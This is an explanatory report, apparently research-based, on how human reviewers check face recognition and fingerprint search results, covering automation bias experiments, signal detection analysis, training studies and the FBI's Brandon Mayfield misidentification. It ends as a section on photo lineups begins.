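A stricter threshold makes each remaining false match harder for reviewers to catch, but it leaves far fewer of them. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches. If reviewers accept 8.5 percent of them, 85 get past review. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 produces 10, and if reviewers accept 21 percent of those, about two get past review.

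Researchers still dispute how much people and algorithms agree about which faces look similar. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared the judgements of 4,000 people with those of commercial and open-source algorithms. The two generally agreed, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, and people who were naturally better at recognising faces agreed with the algorithms at least 15 percent more often. If that also holds for false matches, choosing reviewers with this ability may help less than their test scores suggest, because lookalikes that fool the algorithms may also fool them.

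On the proficiency test, however, Towler and colleagues found that ten open-source algorithms tended to give lower similarity scores to the pairs of different people that humans rated as more alike. The average rank correlation was −0.19, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. For same-person pairs it was 0.27. But the test contained only seven pairs of different people, all chosen to be difficult, and people and algorithms could disagree about the order of a few close lookalikes while still agreeing about faces in general.

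People and algorithms evidently do not make all the same errors, since untrained people caught 79 percent of even the most convincing false matches in the commercial test. People can use scars, marks and ears that an algorithm may ignore. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the power of partnership* that a person somewhat less accurate than the machine can still improve on it when the two judge separately, probably because of these differences.

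### Training and experience

The usual remedy for poor reviewing is a training course. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) examined eleven courses for police, passport and border staff and tested four. All eleven teach facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison. Only two cover how often people get such comparisons wrong.

A short course can leave reviewers more confident in their face comparisons without making them more accurate. Two one-hour online courses did not improve students' accuracy. A half-day course did not improve the accuracy of 204 Australian government staff, who had done this work for seven years on average, yet 93 percent of them believed they had improved. In a control group that took a course on conflict resolution instead, 31 percent believed they had improved.

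A three-day course for British police staff did slightly better. Trainees' scores rose to 93 percent on the easy Glasgow test but did not improve on a test made to resemble their casework, which used poor-quality images such as CCTV stills. They scored 72 percent on that test after the course, compared with 71 percent for untrained students.

Experience doesn't seem to help either. The Australian passport officers had between two months and 26 years of experience, and those with more did no better. This is probably because they seldom find out whether they were right. If an officer overlooks a fraudulent application, the passport is issued and usually nobody compares the faces again. The officer can repeat the mistake for years and take the lack of complaints as a sign of skill.

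Senior colleagues mentor facial examiners, discuss their comparisons with them and tell them when they are wrong. Towler and colleagues think this mentoring may explain examiners' accuracy better than formal courses do, and cite an experiment in which weaker performers improved after working with stronger ones. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of security staff who check identity documents, also recommends practice with feedback.

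But feedback has not been shown to solve the problem. All eleven courses gave trainees feedback on practice exercises, and the short ones still failed, so a few hours of feedback are evidently not enough. Examiners may also have been good with faces before training, and people who are good at the work may be more likely to stay in it. Researchers would need to follow recruits for several years to separate talent from training. In the meantime, employers can test applicants before hiring them. White and colleagues also suggest adding known matches to the daily lists to measure how often staff miss them. Telling staff their results would give them some of the feedback they now lack.

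## How seeing the machine's answer first changes the judgement

A reviewer may accept a false match because they can't tell the two faces apart or because they are too ready to answer "same". Tests of people working without a machine's answer mostly reveal the first problem. Seeing that answer next to the faces seems to add the second. Psychologists distinguish the two problems using signal detection theory, a statistical model of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence.

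### Sensitivity and criterion

In the model, each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of likeness. Pairs that show the same person give a stronger impression on average than pairs that show different people, but the two ranges overlap, as an algorithm's similarity scores do. The reviewer answers "same" whenever the impression is stronger than a personal cutoff, called the criterion. The criterion works like the threshold in a face search, except that nobody sets it and the reviewer may not know where it is.

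Let H be the share of same-person pairs to which the reviewer answers "same", and F the share of different-person pairs to which the reviewer also answers "same". If both kinds of impression follow bell curves of equal width, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

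The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 for a reviewer who is guessing and grows as the reviewer gets better at telling the pairs apart. The criterion, c, is the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the reviewer leans towards "different" and negative when the reviewer leans towards "same".

For example, a reviewer with an H of 84 percent and an F of 16 percent has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If the cutoff drops by half a standard deviation, H rises to 93 percent and F to 31 percent. d′ is still 2, but c is now −0.5. The reviewer can distinguish faces as well as before, but accepts nearly twice as many pairs of different people. If the pairs of different people are the machine's false matches, the reviewer now catches 69 percent of them, down from 84 percent.

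### Labels that carry no information

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit. Half of the pairs showed the same person. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a coloured label next to each pair with an earlier decision, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a human. The researchers left out of the analysis 33 volunteers who got an easy pair of celebrities wrong.

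The labels were useless as evidence, because each pair was labelled "same" for half of the volunteers and "different" for the other half. Volunteers were still more likely to answer "same" when they saw a "same" label. H was 0.72 and F was 0.25 with a "same" label, compared with 0.66 and 0.17 with a "different" label. d′ was 1.24 with a "same" label and 1.38 with a "different" label, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion was 0.05 with a "same" label and 0.27 with a "different" label.

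Without any label, F was 0.19. If the different-person pairs were a machine's false matches, a reviewer who saw only the faces would accept 19 in 100, and one who also saw the machine's "same" would accept 25 in 100. Averaged over all pairs, ratings differed by 0.39 of a step between the two labels. Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step on the rating scale, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain", but that applies to the middle of the scale.

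Labels from a supposed human had almost the same effect as labels from a supposed computer. The gap in F between "same" and "different" labels was 8.3 percentage points for the human and 8.7 for the computer. Yet 18 percent of the volunteers asked about a human said they did not trust one to identify a person, compared with only 8 percent of those asked about a computer. The apparent automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to go along with an earlier decision, and a colleague's opinion could be just as hard to set aside.

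### Criterion or attention?

Fysh and Bindemann had already shown in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) that labels sway people, but they suggested another reason, that people might look at the label instead of the faces. This would make them worse at telling the faces apart, so d′ would fall.

Their three experiments imitated the work of officers who supervise automatic passport gates. In each experiment, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. In the first two experiments, the on-screen label was right for 60 percent of pairs, wrong for 20 percent and "unresolved" for the rest. The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels. Even so, the students judged 81 percent of same-person pairs correctly when the label was correct and 72 percent when it was wrong. For different-person pairs, the figures were 69 and 61 percent.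 The researchers told the second group to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The labels then had more influence, with accuracy on different-person pairs at 70 percent when the label was correct and 48 percent when it was wrong.

Lost attention and a shifted criterion both predict that people do better with correct labels than with wrong ones. To separate them, one has to sort the answers by what the label was, not by whether it was right. Doing this with the published averages gives:

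| Instruction | Label | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same | 0.81 | 0.39 | 1.16 | −0.30 |
| Ignore the labels | Unresolved | 0.76 | 0.37 | 1.04 | −0.19 |
| Ignore the labels | Different | 0.72 | 0.31 | 1.08 | −0.04 |
| Check each pair | Same | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| Check each pair | Unresolved | 0.74 | 0.31 | 1.14 | −0.07 |
| Check each pair | Different | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

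Students who tried to ignore the labels distinguished the faces no worse with a "same" or "different" label than with "unresolved". Their criterion moved by 0.26, about as much as the Maryland volunteers' did. Among students who checked the labels, the criterion moved by 0.60, and d′ was slightly lower when the label was "same" or "different". Attention may have played some part in that group's results, but these are group averages, and each student saw only three different-person pairs with a "same" label.

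Participants in the Maryland experiment judged only twelve pairs of faces and had no time limit, so they had little reason to look carelessly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a label can bias people who are still looking properly at the faces. It can't rule out that attention wanders in a real job, where an officer who has watched a gate make correct decisions all day might well stop looking.

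In their third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann tried to build students' trust in the labels. They showed no wrong labels for the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 they also told students after each answer whether it was right. In the final 70 pairs, a wrong label lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points on same-person pairs and 39 points on different-person pairs. The 39-point figure is uncertain because it depends on only 30 answers, one from each student, to different-person pairs labelled "same".

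Signal detection theory also can't determine from H and F alone whether a "same" label changes what people see or only what they are willing to conclude. If the label made every pair look slightly more alike, the two rates would change exactly as they would if people saw the faces as before but lowered their cutoff.

### How much weight the machine deserves

The ideal response to an uninformative label is to ignore it, but it would be foolish to ignore a label that is nearly always right. To make as few errors as possible, a reviewer whose errors are independent of the software's should use this criterion:

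c = −ln(O) / d′

Here O is the odds that the pair shows one person, given the software's answer. Suppose the software is right on 41 of every 42 pairs, and a reviewer has a d′ of 1.67, which is typical of untrained people on a fairly hard test. When the software answers "same", O is 41 and the best criterion is about −2.2. With that criterion, the reviewer would overrule about one in 900 correct matches and catch only 8 percent of false ones. Errors per 1,000 matches would fall from 23.8 to 22.9.

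So even a perfectly calibrated reviewer of ordinary ability adds almost nothing to the accuracy of good software, and achieves that small gain by nearly always agreeing with it. This calculation assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If accepting a false match does 41 times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the best criterion returns to zero, where it would be if the software had given no answer. The reviewer then catches about 80 percent of the false matches, but cannot do so without also overruling about 20 percent of the true ones.

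### People with accurate software

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested how people use accurate software. In five experiments, people recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then 84 more with the software's answer beneath the faces. Half of the pairs showed different people. The researchers used a real neural network that got all 168 pairs right, and introduced errors by reversing some of its answers. In the first four experiments, they reversed answers on the pairs closest to the network's threshold for a match, where a real error would be most likely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

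| Experiment | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: yes-or-no answers | 97.6 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
| 1b: answers with similarity scores | 97.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| 2a: participants knew the accuracy | 92.9 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| 2a: participants knew the accuracy | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
| 2b: participants did not know the accuracy | 92.9 | 74.3 | 81.2 |
| 2b: participants did not know the accuracy | 54.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
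| 3: software wrong on easy pairs | 90.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| 3: software wrong on hard pairs | 90.5 | 76.5 | 83.1 |

Whenever the software was accurate, people did better with it than without it, but the average person still did worse than the software alone. Control groups that did both halves without the software did not improve, so practice does not explain the gain.

Most errors came from participants overruling the software when it was right. In experiment 1a, people with the software's help got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong. The software was wrong on two, so at least 12 of those 14 errors came from rejecting a correct answer. The participants knew that the software would be right 97.6 percent of the time and could have matched its accuracy by copying every answer.

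Participants also missed the software's errors. In the same experiment, a wrong answer from the software reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points on different-person pairs and 5 points on same-person pairs, compared with people working alone. Only four pairs had a wrong answer, so the exact sizes are unreliable. Experiment 3 is better evidence because it had 32 such pairs. On half of these, between 89 and 99 percent of unaided people had answered correctly. A wrong answer from the software reduced accuracy even on these pairs, although Carragher and Hancock had expected people to correct such obvious mistakes and so do better than the software.

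People thus gave the software too little weight on the many pairs where it was right and too much on the few where it was wrong. They evidently couldn't tell when it was wrong, again partly because people and software tend to find the same pairs difficult. The correlation between human accuracy and the network's similarity score was 0.56 for same-person pairs and a weaker −0.27 for different-person pairs.

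The software with 54.8 percent accuracy did not make people less accurate on average, even when they had heard only that it would be right on "most" trials. Carragher and Hancock take this as a sign that people can roughly judge how accurate a system is while using it. But software can influence people's judgements without changing their average accuracy. In the Maryland experiment, labels that were right half of the time shifted people's criterion but left them about as accurate as people without labels, because the correct labels helped roughly as much as the wrong ones hurt.

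The participants were paid £2.50 and had nothing at stake, so border officers might behave differently. People also differ greatly. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites later research in which some participants got every pair right with the software's help, including the pairs the software got wrong.

In their own experiment, Mueller and colleagues found no relationship between people's general trust in AI and either their accuracy with the software or how far they followed it, so trust may not explain such differences. People who were more accurate on their own made better use of the software's answers, with a correlation of 0.37. The sample was small, at 56 people, and general trust in AI may not be the same as trust in one particular face-matching program.

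### Scores and criminal records beside a face

Face search software often shows a score or personal details beside each candidate. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people recruited online to act as examiners. The researchers took pictures of suspects from real surveillance footage and, for each suspect, found online photos of three similar-looking people who presumably had nothing to do with the crime.

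In one task, researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.21 for the candidate with a score of 98, 3.58 for 90 and 3.20 for 84. But the scores made no difference to whom participants then picked as the robber. Of the 110 who picked someone, 34.5 percent chose the candidate with the highest score, 31.8 percent the middle one and 33.6 percent the lowest.

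The other task replaced the scores with biographies assigned at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes and was recently out on parole, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The biographies affected the similarity ratings less than the scores had, with averages of 3.53 for the man with the convictions and 3.14 for the Coast Guard veteran, but they did change whom people picked. Of the 84 people who chose someone, 51 percent chose the man with the convictions, 26 percent the man who had been in prison at the time, and 23 percent the veteran.

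Oddly, a high score made a face look more like the robber's but did not make people more likely to choose it. Perhaps all three scores seemed high enough, or people used the scores to rate the faces but relied on something else to decide who was guilty. The experiment may also have missed a small effect, because with 110 choices the margin of error on 34.5 percent is about nine percentage points either way.

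The study also does not establish that biographies influence people more than scores do. All the faces in the score task were white and all those in the biography task were Black, while 69 percent of participants were white. People generally find faces of another race harder to compare, which may have made participants rely more on the biography. Many participants also paid little attention. When the researchers later asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, 128 of the 149 participants made at least two mistakes. Their inattention may explain why a quarter of those who picked someone chose a man who could not have been there.

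Neither task included the offender, so the 74 percent of participants who picked a candidate in the score task and the 57 percent who did so in the biography task all picked an innocent person. The design cannot measure how often the same information would lead people to the offender. And in a custody database, every candidate has some kind of police record.

### Scores compared with yes-or-no answers

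Hiding the scores would stop them from affecting the reviewer, but scores also show how close a match came to the threshold. Mueller and colleagues tested whether people can use that information. They made 160 pairs of male faces, with a mix of ethnicities like London's, and only 16 of the pairs showed different people. Londoners judged each pair first without the software's answer and then with it. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The software was right on every pair.

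The two groups had almost the same d′ and improved by about the same amount with the software. Nobody reached 100 percent, although they could have done so by copying the software. But people who saw only yes-or-no answers were more inclined to answer "match", even in their first judgement on each pair, before the software's answer appeared. Most of this change happened within the first 40 pairs. After a run of "match" answers, people had apparently started to expect another.

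The yes-or-no answers may not by themselves have made people so ready to answer "match". A further 111 people judged the same pairs without any software, and they were about as ready to answer "match" as the yes-or-no group. Nine in ten pairs did match, so experience alone could have taught people to expect a match. The scores seem to have kept people more cautious than they would otherwise have been.

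People who saw the scores became much more confident when a score was far from the threshold and only slightly more confident when it was close. In the yes-or-no group, confidence rose by about the same amount for all pairs, including those with scores close to the threshold.

Caution matters most when mismatches are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* lists two studies in which rarity made no significant difference to performance, though several studies have found that it shifts the criterion, meaning how readily people call a pair a match. It is not yet clear whether rarity also changes how people treat a machine's advice.

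The case for showing scores is still weak. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, adding a score to the yes-or-no answer made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants could answer only "same" or "different", so any effect on their confidence would not have shown. Ng (2024), in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, found that scores shown beside wrong answers did not help people judge when to trust the software. Mueller's software made no errors, so her experiments did not test whether scores help people catch them. A low score could warn the reviewer about a false match that barely passes the threshold, but a close lookalike from a database of millions may have a high score, which would make the reviewer more confident in the wrong answer.

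### Hard comparisons

People rely on the machine most when they can't decide for themselves. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, a correct answer from the software helped most with the pairs that unaided people found hardest. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) examines what this reliance means when the software is wrong. Its 320 participants each judged 30 pairs. They answered first, then saw the machine's suggestion with a similarity score, and could change their answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the suggestion.

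| Machine's accuracy | Normal pairs: before | Normal pairs: after | Hard pairs: before | Hard pairs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 71 | 80 | 58 | 65 |
| 50 | 69 | 66 | 55 | 56 |
| 5 | 64 | 61 | 54 | 38 |

On normal pairs, people mostly resisted the machine that was nearly always wrong. On hard pairs, it lowered their accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than twice as much as the machine that was nearly always right raised it. The hard pairs were not much harder than the normal ones, since people working alone got 57 percent of them right, compared with 67 percent of the normal pairs. People also rated the accurate and inaccurate machines as about equally useful on the hard pairs.

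A real search can do as badly as a machine with 5 percent accuracy, because a search for someone who is not on file can return only wrong candidates. The comparison is limited, though, because 24 of the 30 pairs in this experiment showed the same person, so the bad machine's usual mistake was to answer "different" when the faces matched. The results therefore mainly show people giving up correct matches, not accepting false ones. Each group also had only 20 people, and their scores varied widely.

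The participants in this experiment committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, and many still changed it. Answering first records what a person thought without the machine, but it doesn't stop the machine's answer from changing the final decision.

People depend most on the machine when faces are blurred or partly hidden, as they often are in police searches. Mueller and colleagues describe a repeat of the Maryland experiment by Barragan and colleagues in which some faces were masked, and the labels had more influence on judgements of the masked faces. Professional experience may not remove the problem. When Ng tested people who match faces for a living alongside novices, both groups did worse on the pairs where the AI's advice was wrong.

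## Fingerprint examiners and ranked candidate lists

Most people in the face-matching experiments had no training. Fingerprint examiners at the FBI train for two years, but they too work from candidate lists, which can mislead them.

### How an examiner works from a search

Many crime laboratories examine fingerprints in four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The Justice Department's *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues* describes how the FBI Laboratory applied this procedure in 2004.

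In the analysis, the examiner studies the crime-scene print by itself and decides which details are real. The details come in three sizes: the overall pattern, such as a loop or an arch; the points where ridges end or fork; and tiny features such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. A complete fingerprint has 75 to 175 points, but a crime-scene print often shows only a small part of the finger. Pressure or a wrinkled surface can also hide a point or create the appearance of one. Examiners should finish the analysis before they look at any print on file, because someone who has just seen a clear print may see its details in an unclear one.

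The FBI's search program uses the points an examiner marks to return a ranked list of 10 or 20 candidates. The ranking is informative, since the print the examiner chose had ranked first in more than 80 percent of the searches that led the FBI to an identification. This figure may overstate the program's accuracy a little, because the examiners had seen the ranking when they chose.

The examiner then compares the candidates with the crime-scene print and reaches a conclusion. The FBI required no minimum number of matching points, but a single difference that the examiner could not explain ruled out an identification. Examiners could not report a "probable" identification. For verification, a second examiner repeated the comparison, knowing that a colleague had already made an identification.

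### The search that led to Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations and sent images of fingerprints from the bag to other countries for help. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* traces what happened to one of those fingerprints.

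Terry Green, a supervisor at the FBI Laboratory, searched for the print in databases that held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The file of arrest prints returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom police had fingerprinted when he was a teenager, after an arrest that led to no conviction. Green concluded that Mayfield had left the print and stopped comparing it with the other candidates on that list, as was normal in the laboratory. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience who worked for the laboratory on contract, verified the identification on 19 March.

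The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. As the Inspector General explains in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), Daoud was not in the FBI's database, so every candidate was wrong.

### Features that appeared after the comparison

Experiments that record only "same" or "different" can't show whether a machine's answer changes what people see or only what they conclude. The Mayfield case offers better evidence. Green marked the crime-scene print for the search before he had seen Mayfield's print, and he interpreted it again afterwards. Investigators could later check both interpretations against the prints of the man who had left the crime-scene print.

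Green had marked seven points for the search. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, he changed five of them after seeing Mayfield's print. He relabeled three forks as ridge endings and one ending as a fork, and he moved one point down a ridge. All five changes made the crime-scene print look more like Mayfield's. Green's first interpretation had been right in four of the five.

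He eventually charted 15 points of agreement. Ten were real points on Daoud's finger, but the FBI had the right type for only three of them and confused endings with forks in the other seven. The remaining five points did not exist. They lay in blurred or ambiguous parts of the print, and the Inspector General found little or no reason to mark them without Mayfield's print as a guide.

The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. Green took Mayfield seriously as a candidate because the two prints really did resemble each other. He then used Mayfield's print to interpret the unclear parts of the crime-scene print, and counted the result as further resemblance. The last five points therefore made the evidence look much stronger without adding anything to it.

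The examiners also counted tiny details that agreed with Mayfield's print and apparently dismissed the many that did not as distortion. Michael Wieners, the unit chief who reviewed the identification, found a pair of dots between two ridges "very persuasive". The dots appear in one print that the army took of Mayfield's finger, but not in another it took the same day or in his arrest prints. None of the tiny details that the FBI relied on corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger.

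The upper left part of the crime-scene print did not match Mayfield's print at all. Green decided it came from a separate touch, possibly by another person. But the ridges ran consistently across the gap between the two parts and the pressure was the same on both sides, which suggested a single touch. Wieners said this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation.

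No written rule prohibited any of this. The Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* notes that the governing documents totaled 11 pages and did not mention circular reasoning. Some experienced examiners also defend going back and forth between two prints, since a clear print can draw attention to a real detail that the examiner missed at first. But without a written record of the first interpretation, it is hard to tell a correction from a mistake. Green left a partial record only because the search program required one.

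### An extremely unusual resemblance

The Inspector General considered the resemblance between the two men's prints extremely unusual. Ten points lay in similar positions, with the same numbers of ridges between them. Published examples of similar prints from different people had no more than eight or nine such points, even after cropping to leave out the differences. If such resemblances almost never occur, the Mayfield case may reveal little about ordinary fingerprint work.

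The Inspector General also gives the main reason to doubt this. A database search returns the closest of a huge number of prints, which are "those prints most likely to confuse an examiner". As with faces, a resemblance that is very rare between any two individuals can still turn up regularly in large searches. If it occurs once in 100 million comparisons, a search of the FBI's 470 million prints would be expected to find about five.

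In *Latent Fingerprint Examination*, a review for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Thompson, Black and colleagues (2017) concluded that ridge patterns vary greatly between people, but that the literature gives no adequate basis for judging how rare a particular set of features is.

Kenneth Smith, a fingerprint examiner, spent 14 years on a board that investigated errors by certified examiners. He recalled 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one of which involved a candidate from a computer search. This suggests that searches increase the risk of false identification, but confirming it would require knowing what share of correct identifications also began with a search. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* also cites Koehler and Liu (2021) as evidence that lookalike prints carry a greater risk of false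 identification.

Some members of a panel of fingerprint experts whom the FBI consulted in June 2004 thought Green had trusted the search system too much. The Inspector General disagreed, because the program had ranked three other people above Mayfield and Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without identifying anyone. Green does not seem to have just deferred to the machine. The search contributed to the error mainly by finding a lookalike print, and an examiner who did not trust the ranking would still have had to recognize that it came from someone else.

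### Verification by people who knew the answer

Several panel members also thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the later examinations. The Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that it had affected Massey, the official verifier. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, but he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and colleagues said he would not let another examiner's opinion influence him. Wieners, who was not acting as a formal verifier, admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review.

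The Inspector General gave weight to the fact that an outsider had made the same mistake. Kenneth Moses, a former San Francisco police examiner whom Mayfield's lawyers picked and the court appointed, also identified the print as Mayfield's. Moses was independent of the FBI, so loyalty within the laboratory can't explain his error. But his examination was not blind, because he knew the FBI's conclusion. In a later presentation, he described finding eight corresponding points, after which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

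At least two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither raised a formal objection. One decided the comparison was too difficult for the time he had. The other was worried about the upper left part but returned the prints to Green because he too was short of time.

FBI verifiers almost never refused to confirm an identification. Wieners had been a unit chief since 2001, and his unit had made thousands of identifications, but he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. Perhaps the first examiners were careful enough to make almost no errors, or perhaps the verifiers were missing the errors they made. The number of refusals doesn't show which, because nobody knows how many false identifications reached the verifiers.

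After the Mayfield error, the FBI had different examiners, who did not know the original conclusions, re-examine 16 earlier identifications made from digital images. They confirmed all 16, according to the Inspector General. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a serious problem. Even if one in six identifications were false, a random sample of 16 would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time. The Inspector General also criticised the choice of cases, because the use of a digital image had not caused the error, and suggested re-examining cases that rested on a single print from a database search.

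### The Spanish objection and the arrest

On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. The Inspector General found that within two days the FBI Laboratory told investigators it was "absolutely confident" in its identification. The Laboratory had not yet asked the Spanish examiners for their reasons. Green and Wieners looked at the prints again, but nobody gave them to a new examiner.

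Wieners flew to Madrid to defend the identification on 21 April. The Spanish examiners said they had found eight points of similarity, but also differences, including in the upper left part of the print, and they agreed to look again. Spanish officials later said that three teams did so and found differences they could not reconcile. These teams knew the FBI's conclusion, so reviewers who know an earlier conclusion don't always agree with it.

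Meanwhile, FBI agents were watching Mayfield around the clock. They secretly searched his home and office and found nothing that linked him to the bombings. They also found no record of foreign travel, and his passport had expired. Investigators developed theories to explain these findings instead of treating them as a reason to doubt the fingerprint. They suggested that Mayfield might have travelled under a false name, or that he might have touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Spain.

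Agents looked into Mayfield's life only because of the fingerprint, and they learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The laboratory had not known either fact when it made the identification. But Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have looked at the identification more sceptically and caught the error if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's religion and his work for the terrorist had probably contributed to the failure to reconsider the identification.

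After journalists began asking about an American suspect, the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, which allowed it to hold him without charging him. In an affidavit, an agent told the judge that the fingerprint was a "100% identification" but also mentioned the Spanish doubts.

On 19 May, the day Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's, the Spanish police told the FBI they had identified Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, after two weeks in jail, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. The government later apologised and paid him $2 million, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents.

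### The order of the list

Mayfield was fourth on his list, so his case is not a good test of whether examiners favour the candidates at the top. Dror and colleagues (2012) tested this by giving 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 candidate lists, an average of 160 each, during their normal casework. Each list had 15 prints, which made 55,200 comparisons. Some lists included the matching print, and the researchers varied its position from top to bottom.

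The correct print's position in the candidate list affected how often examiners missed it, either by excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive. Position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, and examiners made some of them even though the correct print was further down. Such an error puts an innocent person under suspicion while the person who left the print escapes notice. An examiner who stops at the first identification, as Green did, may never reach the correct print.

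The similarity scores of the correct prints had no apparent effect. This resembles the face experiment in which scores did not change whom people picked, and it suggests that hiding the scores would not be enough if examiners could still see the order.

How much of the pattern comes from position alone depends on how the researchers ordered the wrong prints. If they kept the computer's order, the prints near the top were also the closest lookalikes, and examiners would have confused them with the right print more often wherever they appeared. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* says that the researchers randomised the whole order, which would rule this out, and that examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

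Giving the first candidate extra attention is reasonable when the ranking is usually right. But when the person who left the print is not on file, an examiner who has learned to expect the match at the top may accept a similar print too readily. The experiment took place during normal casework, where examiners had reason to be careful. It provides better evidence of where on the candidate list false identifications occur than of how often examiners make them.

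### Examiners who reversed their own decisions

Examiners can change their judgement of the same prints. Dror and Charlton (2006) showed fingerprint examiners pairs of prints they had judged before, along with a story that the suspect either had confessed, which implied a match, or had a verified alibi, which implied no match. The examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgements, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. The stories had more influence on difficult prints.

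The stories may not account for the whole 17 percent, because people sometimes change their minds about a hard comparison when they see it again. The experiment also did not involve a machine's answer. But a confession and a colleague's identification both lead an examiner to expect a particular conclusion, so the result gives some reason to worry about verifiers who know the first decision. The Mayfield case suggests one way this might happen, since an examiner can more easily find details in an unclear print that support the expected answer.

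### What the FBI changed

The FBI changed its procedures after the Mayfield error. By 2011, when the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations*, examiners had to complete and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any print on file. A reviewer can then see which details the examiner found unaided and which the examiner noted only during the comparison. The laboratory had also adopted procedures for blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first examiner's conclusion.

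The Inspector General noted in 2011 that some other laboratories did not require examiners to finish the analysis before starting the comparison. In 2023, examiners were still calling for laboratories to remove scores and shuffle candidate lists, which suggests that ranked lists remained in use.

The FBI had made less progress on deciding how much agreement between prints is enough for an identification. The Inspector General had recommended research towards more objective criteria, but in 2011 several of the most significant recommendations still depended on unfinished research. The database had grown from 47 million people at the time of the Mayfield search to more than 67 million in the criminal file alone, giving each search more chances to find a similar print from a different person.

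## How photo lineups and second looks repeat the first error

After a face search produces a name, American police often test the match by showing a witness that person's photo among photos of other people. The witness may know nothing about the search, so her choice looks like independent evidence. But if the search found a lookalike, the resemblance that caused the false match is likely to mislead her too.

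### Why the witness picks the lookalike

A photo lineup usually contains one suspect and several fillers, people the police know are innocent. The fillers protect an innocent suspect. If the offender isn't in the lineup and the witness picks someone anyway, she will often pick a filler, and police will know she is wrong. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data using a multinomial processing tree model* explains that this protection fails when the suspect stands out from the fillers.

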